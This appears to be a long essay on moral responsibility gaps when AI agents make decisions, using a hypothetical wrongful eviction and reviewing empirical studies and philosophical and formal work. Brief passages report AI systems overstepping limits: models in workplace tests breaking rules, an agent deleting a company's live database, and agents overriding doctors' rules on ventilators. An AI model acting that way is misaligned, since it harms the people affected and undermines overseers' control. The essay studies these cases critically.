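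Finally, the system has the clerk decide only whether this filing may go to court, not whether the payment records are reliable or whether a payment plan would be better. The clerk can say yes or no without looking into the tenant's history, but would have to look into it to decide what to do about the tenant.

None of this requires deception, and some of it is unavoidable. A clerk facing 2,000 unsorted accounts would probably find fewer mistakes, not more.

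### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, report interviews with 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace. They found AI in three roles:

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Check the AI's suggestion against their own judgement | A radiologist whose software flags possible abnormalities |
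| Arbiter | The AI | Explain the decision to the person it affects | A banker whose customer has failed an automated loan assessment |
| Manager | The AI, unless someone objects | Follow the output or justify departing from it | A crew member at a chain whose software assigns the work |

Workers who used an AI assistant wanted help checking it. One radiologist wanted a warning when poor scan quality made the software's reading less reliable.

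Workers under an AI arbiter had a harder problem, because customers asked them for reasons they didn't have. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt after medical events or natural disasters, but the system gave them little opportunity to add that context. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers still answer for decisions they no longer have the authority to make.

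Where the AI acts as a manager, workers may keep the formal power to disagree but be at a disadvantage if they use it. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Workers don't always defer to the AI, though. Staff at one chain followed the scheduling software for a while after each inspection, then went back to arranging the work as they liked.

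The landlord's agents are formally the clerk's assistants, since the clerk has the final say, but they are closer to managers if the clerk has to justify every refusal in writing.

The study can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of the industry, because almost every example of a role came from one sector. The researchers also didn't interview the people who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. Most of the systems scored loans, gave recommendations or scheduled shifts, and did not plan and delegate work as newer agents do. Agents could make the asymmetry worse, since a worker might have to explain the result of a chain of decisions.

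### Explaining a decision somebody else made

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, observed what experts do when they can't easily overrule an AI system but still have to present its decisions. Loan consultants at a large German bank used to decide on loans themselves. Since 2017, an AI system has decided after they enter the customer's details and click "make a decision". When it refuses a loan, it gives them a page of reasons, which they often don't understand. One consultant could not see why an applicant with an above-average income and no debts had an "unstable financial situation".

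The consultants feared that customers would think they were no longer needed, so they kept the page out of sight and gave their own reasons. One found it convenient to say that inflation had led to new income thresholds, since customers had no way of knowing whether this was true. In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a bad credit history. The customer was puzzled because he or she knew of no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted that there must be an entry.

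The consultants chose to invent explanations and are responsible for that, even though they didn't control the refusals. An invented reason may also lead a customer to fix the wrong problem. Answerability requires giving the actual reasons for a decision, so although these customers got an explanation, nobody answered for the refusal.

The same problem had a better outcome at a plant-breeding company. Seed sorters had judged seeds by eye and hand until machines using X-rays and other imaging took over. At first the sorters also made up familiar reasons, such as colour. But the supply chain managers they worked with needed to know which country each batch would suit, and complained that "colour" didn't help. The sorters began studying the machines' images and learned to recognise patterns that might mean late or uneven growth. They still couldn't overrule the machines, but they had developed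 a new expertise.

Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repeated contact. The sorters dealt with the same managers every week, while a bank customer might apply for a loan once in several years and go to another bank instead of arguing. A tenant facing eviction is more like the bank customer, but can't take the case to a different landlord.

The study shows which explanations people accepted, but not that the explanations were correct. Some supply chain managers used the sorters' accounts to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds. In the third workplace, a consumer goods company, senior managers had long doubted the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters openly presented the AI's personality scores as objective facts. One recruiter admitted having no idea why the system had chosen those traits.

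### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, either by acting on bad advice or by missing a problem the machine didn't flag. Claude Code's 97% approval rate does not prove automation bias, because careful users would approve just as many requests if 97% of them were sound. Planted mistakes are a better test, so the finding that paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through is more worrying than the approval rate.

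The landlord could easily confuse the two measures. If only one of the 200 filings is wrong, a clerk who approves them all without reading them is right 99.5% of the time. That record would look excellent in a performance review, but the clerk would have done nothing to protect the tenant who had paid the rent.

The way an organisation talks about its AI also seems to affect managers' judgement. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned individuals nine percentage points less accountability for errors, and the AI eight points more. Fortune (2026) reports that the employee label didn't make people more willing to adopt AI, although companies had hoped it would.

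People can also become better at reviewing AI recommendations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher, Tian Lu, encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Knowing more about AI helps less reliably. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites a study of medical decision software in which people with moderate AI knowledge over-relied on the software more than novices or experts did. Making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias.

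What people are accountable for can affect what they choose to learn about an AI system. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants used an AI's predictions of who would default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This resembles the wilful ignorance of a manager who avoids counting the eligible patients.

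### Losing the skill to check

People who stop making a kind of decision may eventually lose the ability to judge it. One doctor told Lee and colleagues that as a trainee she found the AI tools too opaque to learn from, so she developed her own judgement in other ways before learning to use them. A trainee who relies on such tools from the start may never develop that judgement. At the chain, a crew member missed the contact with managers and colleagues that the software had largely replaced. Workers had learned the job from them and could ask them for exceptions.

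Neither these interviews nor the study by Mayer and colleagues tested people's skills before and after the AI arrived, so they show that opportunities to practise and learn can disappear, but not how much ability people lose as a result. The seed sorters are also a counterexample, since they lost one kind of practice but gained another.

A single estimate of skill loss could be misleading because people use AI in such different ways. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem. They fell into three groups, "cyborgs", "centaurs" and "self-automators", with very different effects on their skills. So an employer who knows only that there is a "human in the loop" can't tell whether that person is still learning.

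Losing a skill matters when an organisation still relies on the person who lost it as a safeguard. An employer who has taken away an employee's chances to practise shares the blame when that employee misses something they would have caught with practice. But losing a skill isn't always a harm. Nobody needs to sort seeds by hand if a machine does it better and someone can still tell when the machine fails.

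### Deferring to people and deferring to machines

People relied on the judgement of others long before AI. A judge relies on a pathologist's report, and a director signs accounts that somebody else prepared. If this reliance meant that their decisions were no longer their own, hardly any decision in a large organisation would belong to anyone.

AI advice can also be good, and a person can add to it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Giving a human banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality, and customers were more likely to follow the joint advice than advice from the AI alone. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses. They found that loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when decisions drew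 on "soft" information, such as impressions of a borrower that are hard to put into numbers, and less when the officers' own interests conflicted with the lender's.

Deference is reasonable when people have grounds for trusting a source and a way to find out if it stops deserving trust. One seed sorter sometimes disagreed with a machine, but concluded that it was the better judge after hearing from buyers that the seed was good. A landlord's clerk who defers to an AI agent on evictions might never hear about a wrongful one. The clerk also can't ask the agent about a doubtful case as easily as they could ask a colleague, unless the landlord has provided a way to do so.

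If the savings bank's customers trust advice more because a banker has approved it, the banker ought to have actually checked it. Similarly, a court might assume from the clerk's approval that somebody has confirmed the debt.

### When an approval is a person's own judgement

One way to test whether an approval expresses a person's judgement is to ask whether they would probably have answered differently if the facts had been different. Suppose 20 of the 200 tenants had paid, instead of one. The clerk, with the same screen and the same 72 seconds, would have approved the same 200 filings. The approvals therefore express no judgement about who owed rent. They may still express a judgement about whether the forms were complete, because the clerk might well have stopped a filing with no address on it.

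By this test, a judgement needs relevant information, enough time and a real chance to refuse. Institutions, as well as clerks, can lack the information. SAFE, a German financial research institute, notes in a white paper that even a bank using an opaque credit score has difficulty telling whether a particular score is wrong.

The test doesn't require anyone to work everything out from scratch. A clerk who compared ten randomly chosen filings with the bank records, found no errors and approved the rest would have judged the system's reliability. That judgement could be wrong, because if one filing in 200 were bad, a sample of ten would include it only 5% of the time. But it would be the clerk's own, and reasonable if the landlord hadn't allowed time to check more.

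A person whose approval fails the test may still be to blame. If the clerk could have opened the payment history with one click and never did, the clerk was careless. If the clerk knew that the court would treat an approval as confirmation of the debt, signing without checking was misleading, much like the loan consultant's invented credit history. But the clerk deserves little blame if they had no access to the records and had already told the landlord that the pace was impossible, particularly if they would have lost their job for refusing to sign.

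### The moral crumple zone and the advice to name one person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in 2019, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, an employee who takes the blame for an automated system protects the organisation behind it. The landlord would put the clerk in that position by telling the tenant that "a member of staff approved the filing". The statement would be true, but it would direct the tenant's anger at someone who could not have seen the mistake.

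In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that systems sold as autonomous often depend on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators who correct them out of sight. They warn that these workers may also be exposed to liability.

Advice to name one accountable human for every decision could make this worse. The expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group supports that advice less than it may seem to. On the panel, 72% agreed with a statement rejecting governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles, 10% were neutral and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed. The panel did not vote on whether every decision needs a named person. That advice came from the article about the panel.

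Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who was in the majority, warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that treating agents as autonomous decision makers does not necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management said agents should not be treated this way in high-stakes decisions, but that it may be fine elsewhere.

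Walsh's distinction also helps in deciding when to name a person as accountable. An agent that manages a calendar may make thousands of small decisions, and anyone named as accountable for each of them would be signing off on more than a person could review. A landlord, by contrast, could afford to have someone properly check each of 200 evictions, and the stakes justify the expense.

The studies RAND cites are the best evidence for naming someone as accountable, because they found that accountability made people more careful. But accountability can only help people who can act on that care. The bankers in the interviews were already accountable to their customers, and more accountability would not have helped them find out why the system had refused a loan. From a survey of 2,891 European leaders, Catalyst concludes that effective AI governance depends less on naming an owner than on building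 accountability into decision rights and performance systems. Its evidence is indirect, since it comes from how organisations manage inclusive workplace culture.

It is therefore worth naming a person as responsible if they can see the relevant records, have time to read them and can stop the process. In the landlord's business, that person is the landlord or a senior manager, who can slow the queue and order a check against the bank records. The clerk could fairly be held responsible for whether the forms are complete, but not for whether the debts are owed until the landlord gives the clerk a way to check.

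## Whether anyone is left to blame

Holding the landlord responsible assumes that the landlord can meet the conditions for responsibility. Matthias argued in 2004 that with some machines nobody meets them, and philosophers have disputed this ever since. The dispute matters most for the version of the tenant's case in which everyone behaved reasonably.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias's conclusion rests on six claims:

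1. Responsibility requires both knowledge and control.
2. Newer programming methods give programmers less control. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and fix each error, but a neural network contains no list of rules to inspect.
3. Events that the maker cannot predict help to shape how an adaptive machine behaves.
4. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use will make errors, and its maker has to allow them.
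5. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
6. Society cannot do without these machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as running 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

Matthias infers that there is a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Whether the claim about supervision holds depends heavily on the task. Matthias's example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist, so requiring an expert to confirm every diagnosis would defeat its purpose. But in the landlord's case, somebody could compare 200 filings with the bank records. Supervision is much harder when a large group of agents exchanges messages all night.

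Matthias's claim that society needs these machines answers the objection that we can blame whoever chose to use them. It is hard to blame a lift company for selling an adaptive system if it has no safer one to sell. But a landlord who uses an agent to pursue arrears could use letters, phone calls and a rent clerk instead. Matthias's argument is therefore weaker for agents that people adopt to save money than for machines that do what nothing else can.

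### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow finds a problem with blaming each of the obvious candidates:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong target. The more autonomous it is, the more it can do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
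- The commanding officer sent the aircraft into action, but that order did not determine which target it would choose.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is unethical, since it is unfair either to the victims, if no one takes responsibility, or to an officer who is blamed for something beyond their control.

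Having a person make the final decision may not solve the problem. A fighter pilot might rely on a computer that marks each aircraft as friend or foe, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is responsible if the computer is wrong. The landlord's clerk relies on the list of debts in much the same way.

Sparrow's requirement applies to killing in war, and it would be too strict for everyday life, where often no one is to blame for an accident. An eviction falls between the two. It uses the power of the state against a named person, so the tenant has a stronger claim to have someone answer for it than the victim of an ordinary accident does.

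### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI can create four distinct gaps in responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
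| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to the people around them | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public official who can justify the decision to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

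Delegation among many agents can widen all four gaps, but it affects moral accountability most directly. To explain the eviction, someone would have to know why the ranking agent picked this tenant, where the false debt came from, and why the filing agent accepted it. Perhaps no employee knows all of this. Good records help, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that experts may be able to explain a system's behaviour afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it.

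The public accountability gap would matter if the landlord were a city council. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems move discretion from case workers to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens cannot meet as they can a case worker. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the welfare systems they ran for US states. An agent that passes work to other companies' agents adds suppliers who may refuse to explain mistakes.

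A longer chain of delegation widens the culpability gap only if it leaves nobody with both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm. The chain's length does not excuse the person who set it up carelessly.

Active responsibility concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who do not realise they have a duty from people who know their duty but lack the training or motivation to fulfil it. Diffusion of responsibility can widen this gap in active responsibility when the chain of delegation is long. It may be the easiest gap to close, and closing it also narrows the culpability gap, because a manager with a clear duty and proper training has fewer excuses.

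### The wish to punish

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a mismatch between people's wish to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it. The evidence for this wish comes from psychology experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even when doing so left them worse off, and tended to match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was.

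As robots do more work, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to blame. Danaher argues that robots lack the mental capacities needed for guilt, while their makers will rarely have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary carelessness is not enough to deserve retribution. Large teams make the problem worse, because each member's share of the blame is small compared with the harm.

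An insurance fund could compensate an evicted tenant without anyone being found at fault, but it could not give the tenant someone to blame. Strict retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, have no reason to object, since no guilty person escapes punishment. Danaher worries more about scapegoating. The landlord's clerk would be an easy scapegoat because the clerk's name is on the approval.

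Danaher rejects the suggestion that building any highly autonomous machine is reckless, because we do not judge the makers of other useful devices that way. Another proposal, taken from military practice, is that a company's senior managers accept in advance that they will answer for what its robots do, as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might fill the gap and would encourage companies to be careful. But a manager who took every precaution could still face punishment for something they could not have prevented, which would be unfair even with advance notice.

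### Doubts about the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that pessimists, who want to restrict or halt AI, and optimists, who want to bridge the responsibility gap, both wrongly assume that the gap exists. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe Tigard's alternative as forward-looking, corrective responsibility. After a wrongful eviction, for example, the landlord could let the tenant return, correct the account and change how the agents work. A victim may want these remedies more than someone to blame. But a duty to put things right does not settle whether the landlord deserved blame, which is the question Matthias raised.

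*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI with older artificial agents, including the bronze giant Talos of Greek myth, the Golem of Jewish legend and early mechanical automata. In each case, people gave the agent limited authority, kept a way to override it and remained responsible for overseeing it. The paper attributes AI's ethical failures to human design choices and poor accountability, and places moral responsibility "unambiguously" with people and institutions. They are a good place to start looking, but the myths show that the worry is old without establishing that somebody is culpable every time. Even if responsibility always lies with humans, we still have to decide between the clerk, the landlord and the software supplier.

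Königs asks whether a responsibility gap would be a problem at all. As Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise this view, existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and the public may lose faith that wrongs can be put right. Insurance could compensate victims. The worry about incentives is weaker than it seems if the gap is genuine, because blame cannot prevent a harm that nobody could have prevented. It is much more serious if a company can create its own excuse by choosing not to find out what its agents do.

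Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two equally sick patients, somebody will die whatever the hospital does, and it may be kind to spare a doctor the choice. The tenant's case is different because there was a right answer, which was not to evict.

Tibebu and Shemtaga use a different ventilator case to argue that agentic systems create an accountability gap. A group of agents reassigns ventilators according to its own predictions, overriding the doctors' rules, and a patient dies. The doctor did not make the decision and the developer could not have foreseen this death, so Tibebu and Shemtaga find no satisfactory answer to who is accountable. But somebody at the hospital gave the agents the power to override the doctors, and that decision is an obvious place to look for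 blame.

### Whether taking a risk means being to blame for the harm

The main reply to Matthias is that people who knowingly deploy an unpredictable system are responsible for taking the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this in some cases. They say a well-trained commander who chooses to use an unpredictable weapon can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians.

Sparrow considers this reply and rejects it for highly autonomous weapons. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells may land off target and is responsible for the deaths they cause. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are more like child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for them.

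*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) draws the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, just as it is to let a learner driver drive alone. This seems right, and it would apply to a landlord who let an untested AI agent prepare evictions.

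It is less clear who is to blame when a reliable system causes harm. Simpson and Müller accept that there may be no one to blame. They call the reliability a system must have its "tolerance level". A bridge may collapse in a flood expected once in 300 years without anyone being at fault, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of resources. With a medicine, only the overall figures can show whether it is reliable enough. If it is acceptable for an anti-malarial drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is substandard. The company is responsible for the harm, because it knew the drug could cause it, and may owe compensation. But if the drug met the required standard, the company is not to blame.

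Someone who takes a risk is to blame for the resulting harm only if taking the risk was wrong. If two landlords are equally reckless and only one evicts a tenant who has paid, both deserve criticism for recklessness, but only that one is to blame for a wrongful eviction. A landlord who took a reasonable risk may owe compensation without deserving blame.

Simpson and Müller argue that the risk from autonomous weapons is reasonable only if it is lower for civilians than the risk from human soldiers and as low as technology allows. Suppose human clerks working alone would have filed to evict three tenants who had paid, and the agents filed against only one. The landlord meets the first condition but fails the second if a simple search of the bank records would have found the missing payment. The landlord is then to blame for this eviction as well as for a careless policy, because the search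 would have prevented the eviction.

A lower total can also be unfairly distributed. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another reduces the total to 11 but multiplies the risk by five for one million people, who could reasonably object. Similarly, the landlord's agents might make fewer mistakes overall but more mistakes about tenants whose relatives pay their rent from another account.

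Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this approach assumes an answer to the hardest question, what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also worry that a standard based on what is technologically feasible would let engineers decide when engineers are to blame. Courts used to rely on doctors' opinions to decide whether treatment was negligent, but have become less willing to do so because those opinions can favour the profession. For the same reason, the company that sold the landlord the agents should not decide how much checking was enough.

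Matthias objects to relying on overall figures for a different reason. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, the executive stranded on the 34th floor still does not know who is responsible. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, has an answer for the individual victim. On this account, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fulfilled the duty. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and he owes the family an account of what happened.

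Kiener concludes that many people are responsible when AI causes harm, since engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have to answer for it. On this view, a careful landlord would have to answer to the tenant for the eviction itself, not only for the decision to use agents. But being answerable in this sense does not imply blame, so Matthias could accept Kiener's conclusion and still say that nobody is culpable. The tenant may also get only a small part of the explanation from each of ten people.

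Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility means. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect it to an older debate about the importance of reactions such as resentment. A harm that happens despite everyone's care leaves a responsibility gap if being responsible means deserving resentment, but may not if it means owing an explanation.

### Whether the AI system could be responsible

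If no person is to blame, perhaps the system is. Floridi and Sanders proposed that artificial agents can count as moral agents at a suitable level of abstraction, meaning a description that leaves out some details. If we described the ranking agent only by how it responds to its surroundings, acts without instruction and adapts, its actions could be good or bad whatever goes on inside it. But Floridi and Sanders separated being the source of a wrong, which may be a reason to modify or delete a program, from being morally responsible for it, and they did not conclude that such an agent deserves blame. This distinction lets the landlord switch off a harmful agent without deciding whether it has a mind, but it does not give the tenant anyone to blame.

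A common objection to blaming AI is that it does not understand what it does. Danaher argues that to be guilty, an agent must know that its action could cause harm, and must intend that harm or be reckless or grossly negligent about it. A system can be very good at reaching a goal without anything like beliefs or sensitivity to moral reasons. Language models complicate this objection because they can discuss moral reasons fluently. In the workplace tests by Li and colleagues, most models that broke the rules later rated most of their own violations as unethical. This shows that a model can recognise a wrong when asked, but it does not show that the model understands why the wrong matters.

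Another objection is that nobody can hold a machine to account. Sparrow imagines docking a robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it, and argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered, and suffered in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person in danger. Sparrow grants that punishment meant to reform an offender may not require suffering. Retraining an agent after a wrongful filing might count as reform, but it is hard to distinguish from repairing a faulty lift.

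People blame machines anyway. Danaher cites a study by Kim and Hinds in which participants held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Another study found that people held less human-looking robots less responsible. A robot's appearance has no bearing on its guilt, so these reactions are poor evidence that machines deserve blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite research by Noh which found that lay people routinely attribute moral agency to AI while denying that it is conscious. These people may have a looser idea of moral agency than most philosophers do, since they do not seem to be mistaking AI for a person.

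### When "autonomous" becomes an excuse

If people blame a machine, they may blame the company behind it less. Danaher warns that companies could exploit this by designing robots to attract blame, for instance by making them look more human and explain less. In the study by Kropp and colleagues, labelling AI an employee shifted some accountability from people to the AI.

Calling an agent "autonomous" may have a similar effect. Medsker and Virmani note that engineers call a system autonomous if it can work without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use the word for a being that can adopt moral principles for itself. They argue that no current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. If an agent deletes a company's live database, it does so after people have designed its training, given it permission to delete the database and approved its use. Saying it acted autonomously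 may seem to explain the failure without identifying anyone responsible.

There is always some human decision to examine, although the people who made it may have had good reason to think it was safe. A supplier has less of an excuse if it advertised the agent as reliable enough to work without supervision. If the landlord bought the agents because of that promise, the supplier should have to answer to the tenant too.

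## What formal models show about gaps and overlaps in responsibility

Some logicians and computer scientists fix one definition of responsibility and work out which ways of making decisions leave nobody responsible and which leave several people responsible at once. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a person as responsible for an outcome if that person could at some point have prevented it, whatever anyone else did.

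The definition comes from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao quote the principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in 1969 in order to reject it. Frankfurt imagined someone who does a thing for his own reasons, unaware that another person was ready to force him to do it if he hesitated. He couldn't have avoided doing it, but he still seems responsible. The definition therefore works best as a test of who had the power to stop something, which is only part of deciding who is to blame.

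### Three checkers and one wrongful filing

Suppose the landlord replaces the clerk with three checkers, who vote on each court filing without seeing one another's votes. All three approve the filing against the tenant who had paid. Under this definition, the voting rule determines who is responsible.

| Rule | Could one checker have stopped the filing? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (two approvals are enough) | No, because the other two could still have approved it | Nobody |
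| Unanimity (all three must approve) | Yes, any of them could | All three |
| Single decider (only one checker's vote counts) | Yes, that checker could | One |

Majority rule leaves a responsibility gap. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call the overlap under unanimity "diffusion of responsibility". They mean only that at least two agents could each have prevented the outcome. All of them may have been careful, unlike the neglectful bystanders and teams of AI agents seen elsewhere. Naumov and Tao say the overlap might lead to a bystander effect or a "circle of blame", but their proofs cover which powers agents had, not how they behave.

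Overlap can also be a good safeguard. If three checkers each independently spot a bad filing 30% of the time, a single checker lets 70% of bad filings through. Requiring a majority to approve each filing lets 78% through, while requiring all three to approve lets 34% through. Each checker's detection rate would have to fall to about 11% before requiring unanimous approval did no better than one checker at 30%. A landlord who chose a single decider only to simplify blame could end up evicting more tenants who had paid.

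Requiring unanimity can also leave a responsibility gap when the mistake is a failure to act. Naumov and Tao describe the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles, in which the President must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the President refuses to answer an attack, nobody is responsible for the lack of a response, because the President could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys. That is hard to accept as a moral judgement, since a President who decided not to respond would owe the country an explanation.

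The gap under majority rule is also doubtful, because it relies on each checker escaping responsibility by pointing to the other two. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that such claims of missing individual responsibility are too quick and come mainly from the method used. Their later *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) holds people responsible if their action contributed to the outcome and they had an alternative that was less likely to contribute. An action contributes if it passes the threshold test for causes that Porter and colleagues use. Any two approvals were enough for the filing, and each approval in a pair was necessary for that pair to be enough, so all three checkers contributed. Each could have avoided contributing by voting no, so on this definition all three are responsible and majority rule leaves no gap here.

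### Why closing every gap tends to put one person in charge

Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure for yes-or-no decisions has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some point one agent could guarantee either answer. In their example, a university dean can settle a question alone or hand it to a committee of three that votes by majority. The dean is always responsible, because the dean could have decided the matter either way, and no committee member ever is. A landlord who could decide on a filing personally but passes it to three checkers would likewise remain responsible for the result, however many checkers were added.

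The theorem assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far. Naumov and Tao drop this assumption in a game where Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. Bob could have picked the other straw, but it seems unfair to blame him because he didn't know which was which. They therefore consider holding people responsible only if they also knew which choice would prevent the outcome. Under that requirement, whether the landlord's clerk is responsible depends on how we describe the outcome, because the clerk knew how to stop any filing but not which one was wrong.

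Braham and van Hees add another problem, the fragmentation of responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a hiring committee has a three-way tie between Ben and Alice, both voting theorists, and Charlie, an economic statistician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben, so the committee appoints a man who is a voting theorist. Of these two features, by their definition, the member who voted for Alice is responsible only for the appointment of a voting theorist, the member who voted for Charlie is responsible only for the appointment of a man, and only the chair is responsible for both.

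They proved that a procedure with no gaps and no fragmentation must have a dictator, meaning someone who can force any outcome. Later papers describe this as a result about the "discursive dilemma", but it covers decision procedures in general, provided there are at least three possible outcomes. The discursive dilemma arises when a group votes separately on several questions and a rule combines the answers. Suppose a case may go to court only if the answer to all three questions below is yes:

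| | Is the debt real? | Did the tenant get proper notice? | Is the tenant free of special legal protection? | Should the case go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the rule |

When checkers vote on separate questions, their combined answers can send a case to court even though every checker thinks it shouldn't go. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that nobody can be held responsible for such an outcome. Braham and van Hees reply that a checker could have voted against their honest opinion on one question to help block the result, so there is a responsibility gap only if voting that way is morally wrong. A system of AI agents could have the same problem if each agent answered narrow questions and software combined the answers. Its designer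 could avoid this by adding a final vote on whether the case should go to court.

The theorem shows that a procedure without a dictator will produce a gap or fragmentation under some combination of choices. It doesn't show that either is common, and Braham and van Hees acknowledge that this combination may be purely hypothetical. They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or a dictator. Their preference seems right for delegated work, where people such as the landlord and the clerk have different jobs. Fragmentation is more awkward among people with the same job, because they can argue endlessly about whose part mattered more.

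### What changes when agents act in turn

When agents act in turn, the later ones have information that may enable them to prevent the harm. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles, in which Ann must wear the same colour as at least one of the men. If all three choose independently and no man matches Ann, nobody is responsible, since nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first and neither man matches her, both men are responsible, since each could have done so. This closes the gap but creates an overlap. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible for a mismatch, because she can always match one of the men.

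Responsibility gaps can remain even when agents act in turn. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor can't overrule it, and the board could not have guaranteed the governor's support. By this definition, neither is responsible if the state executes an innocent person. Jiang and Naumov note that a different definition, based on "seeing to it" that something happens, would hold the board responsible because its refusal was enough to ensure the execution.

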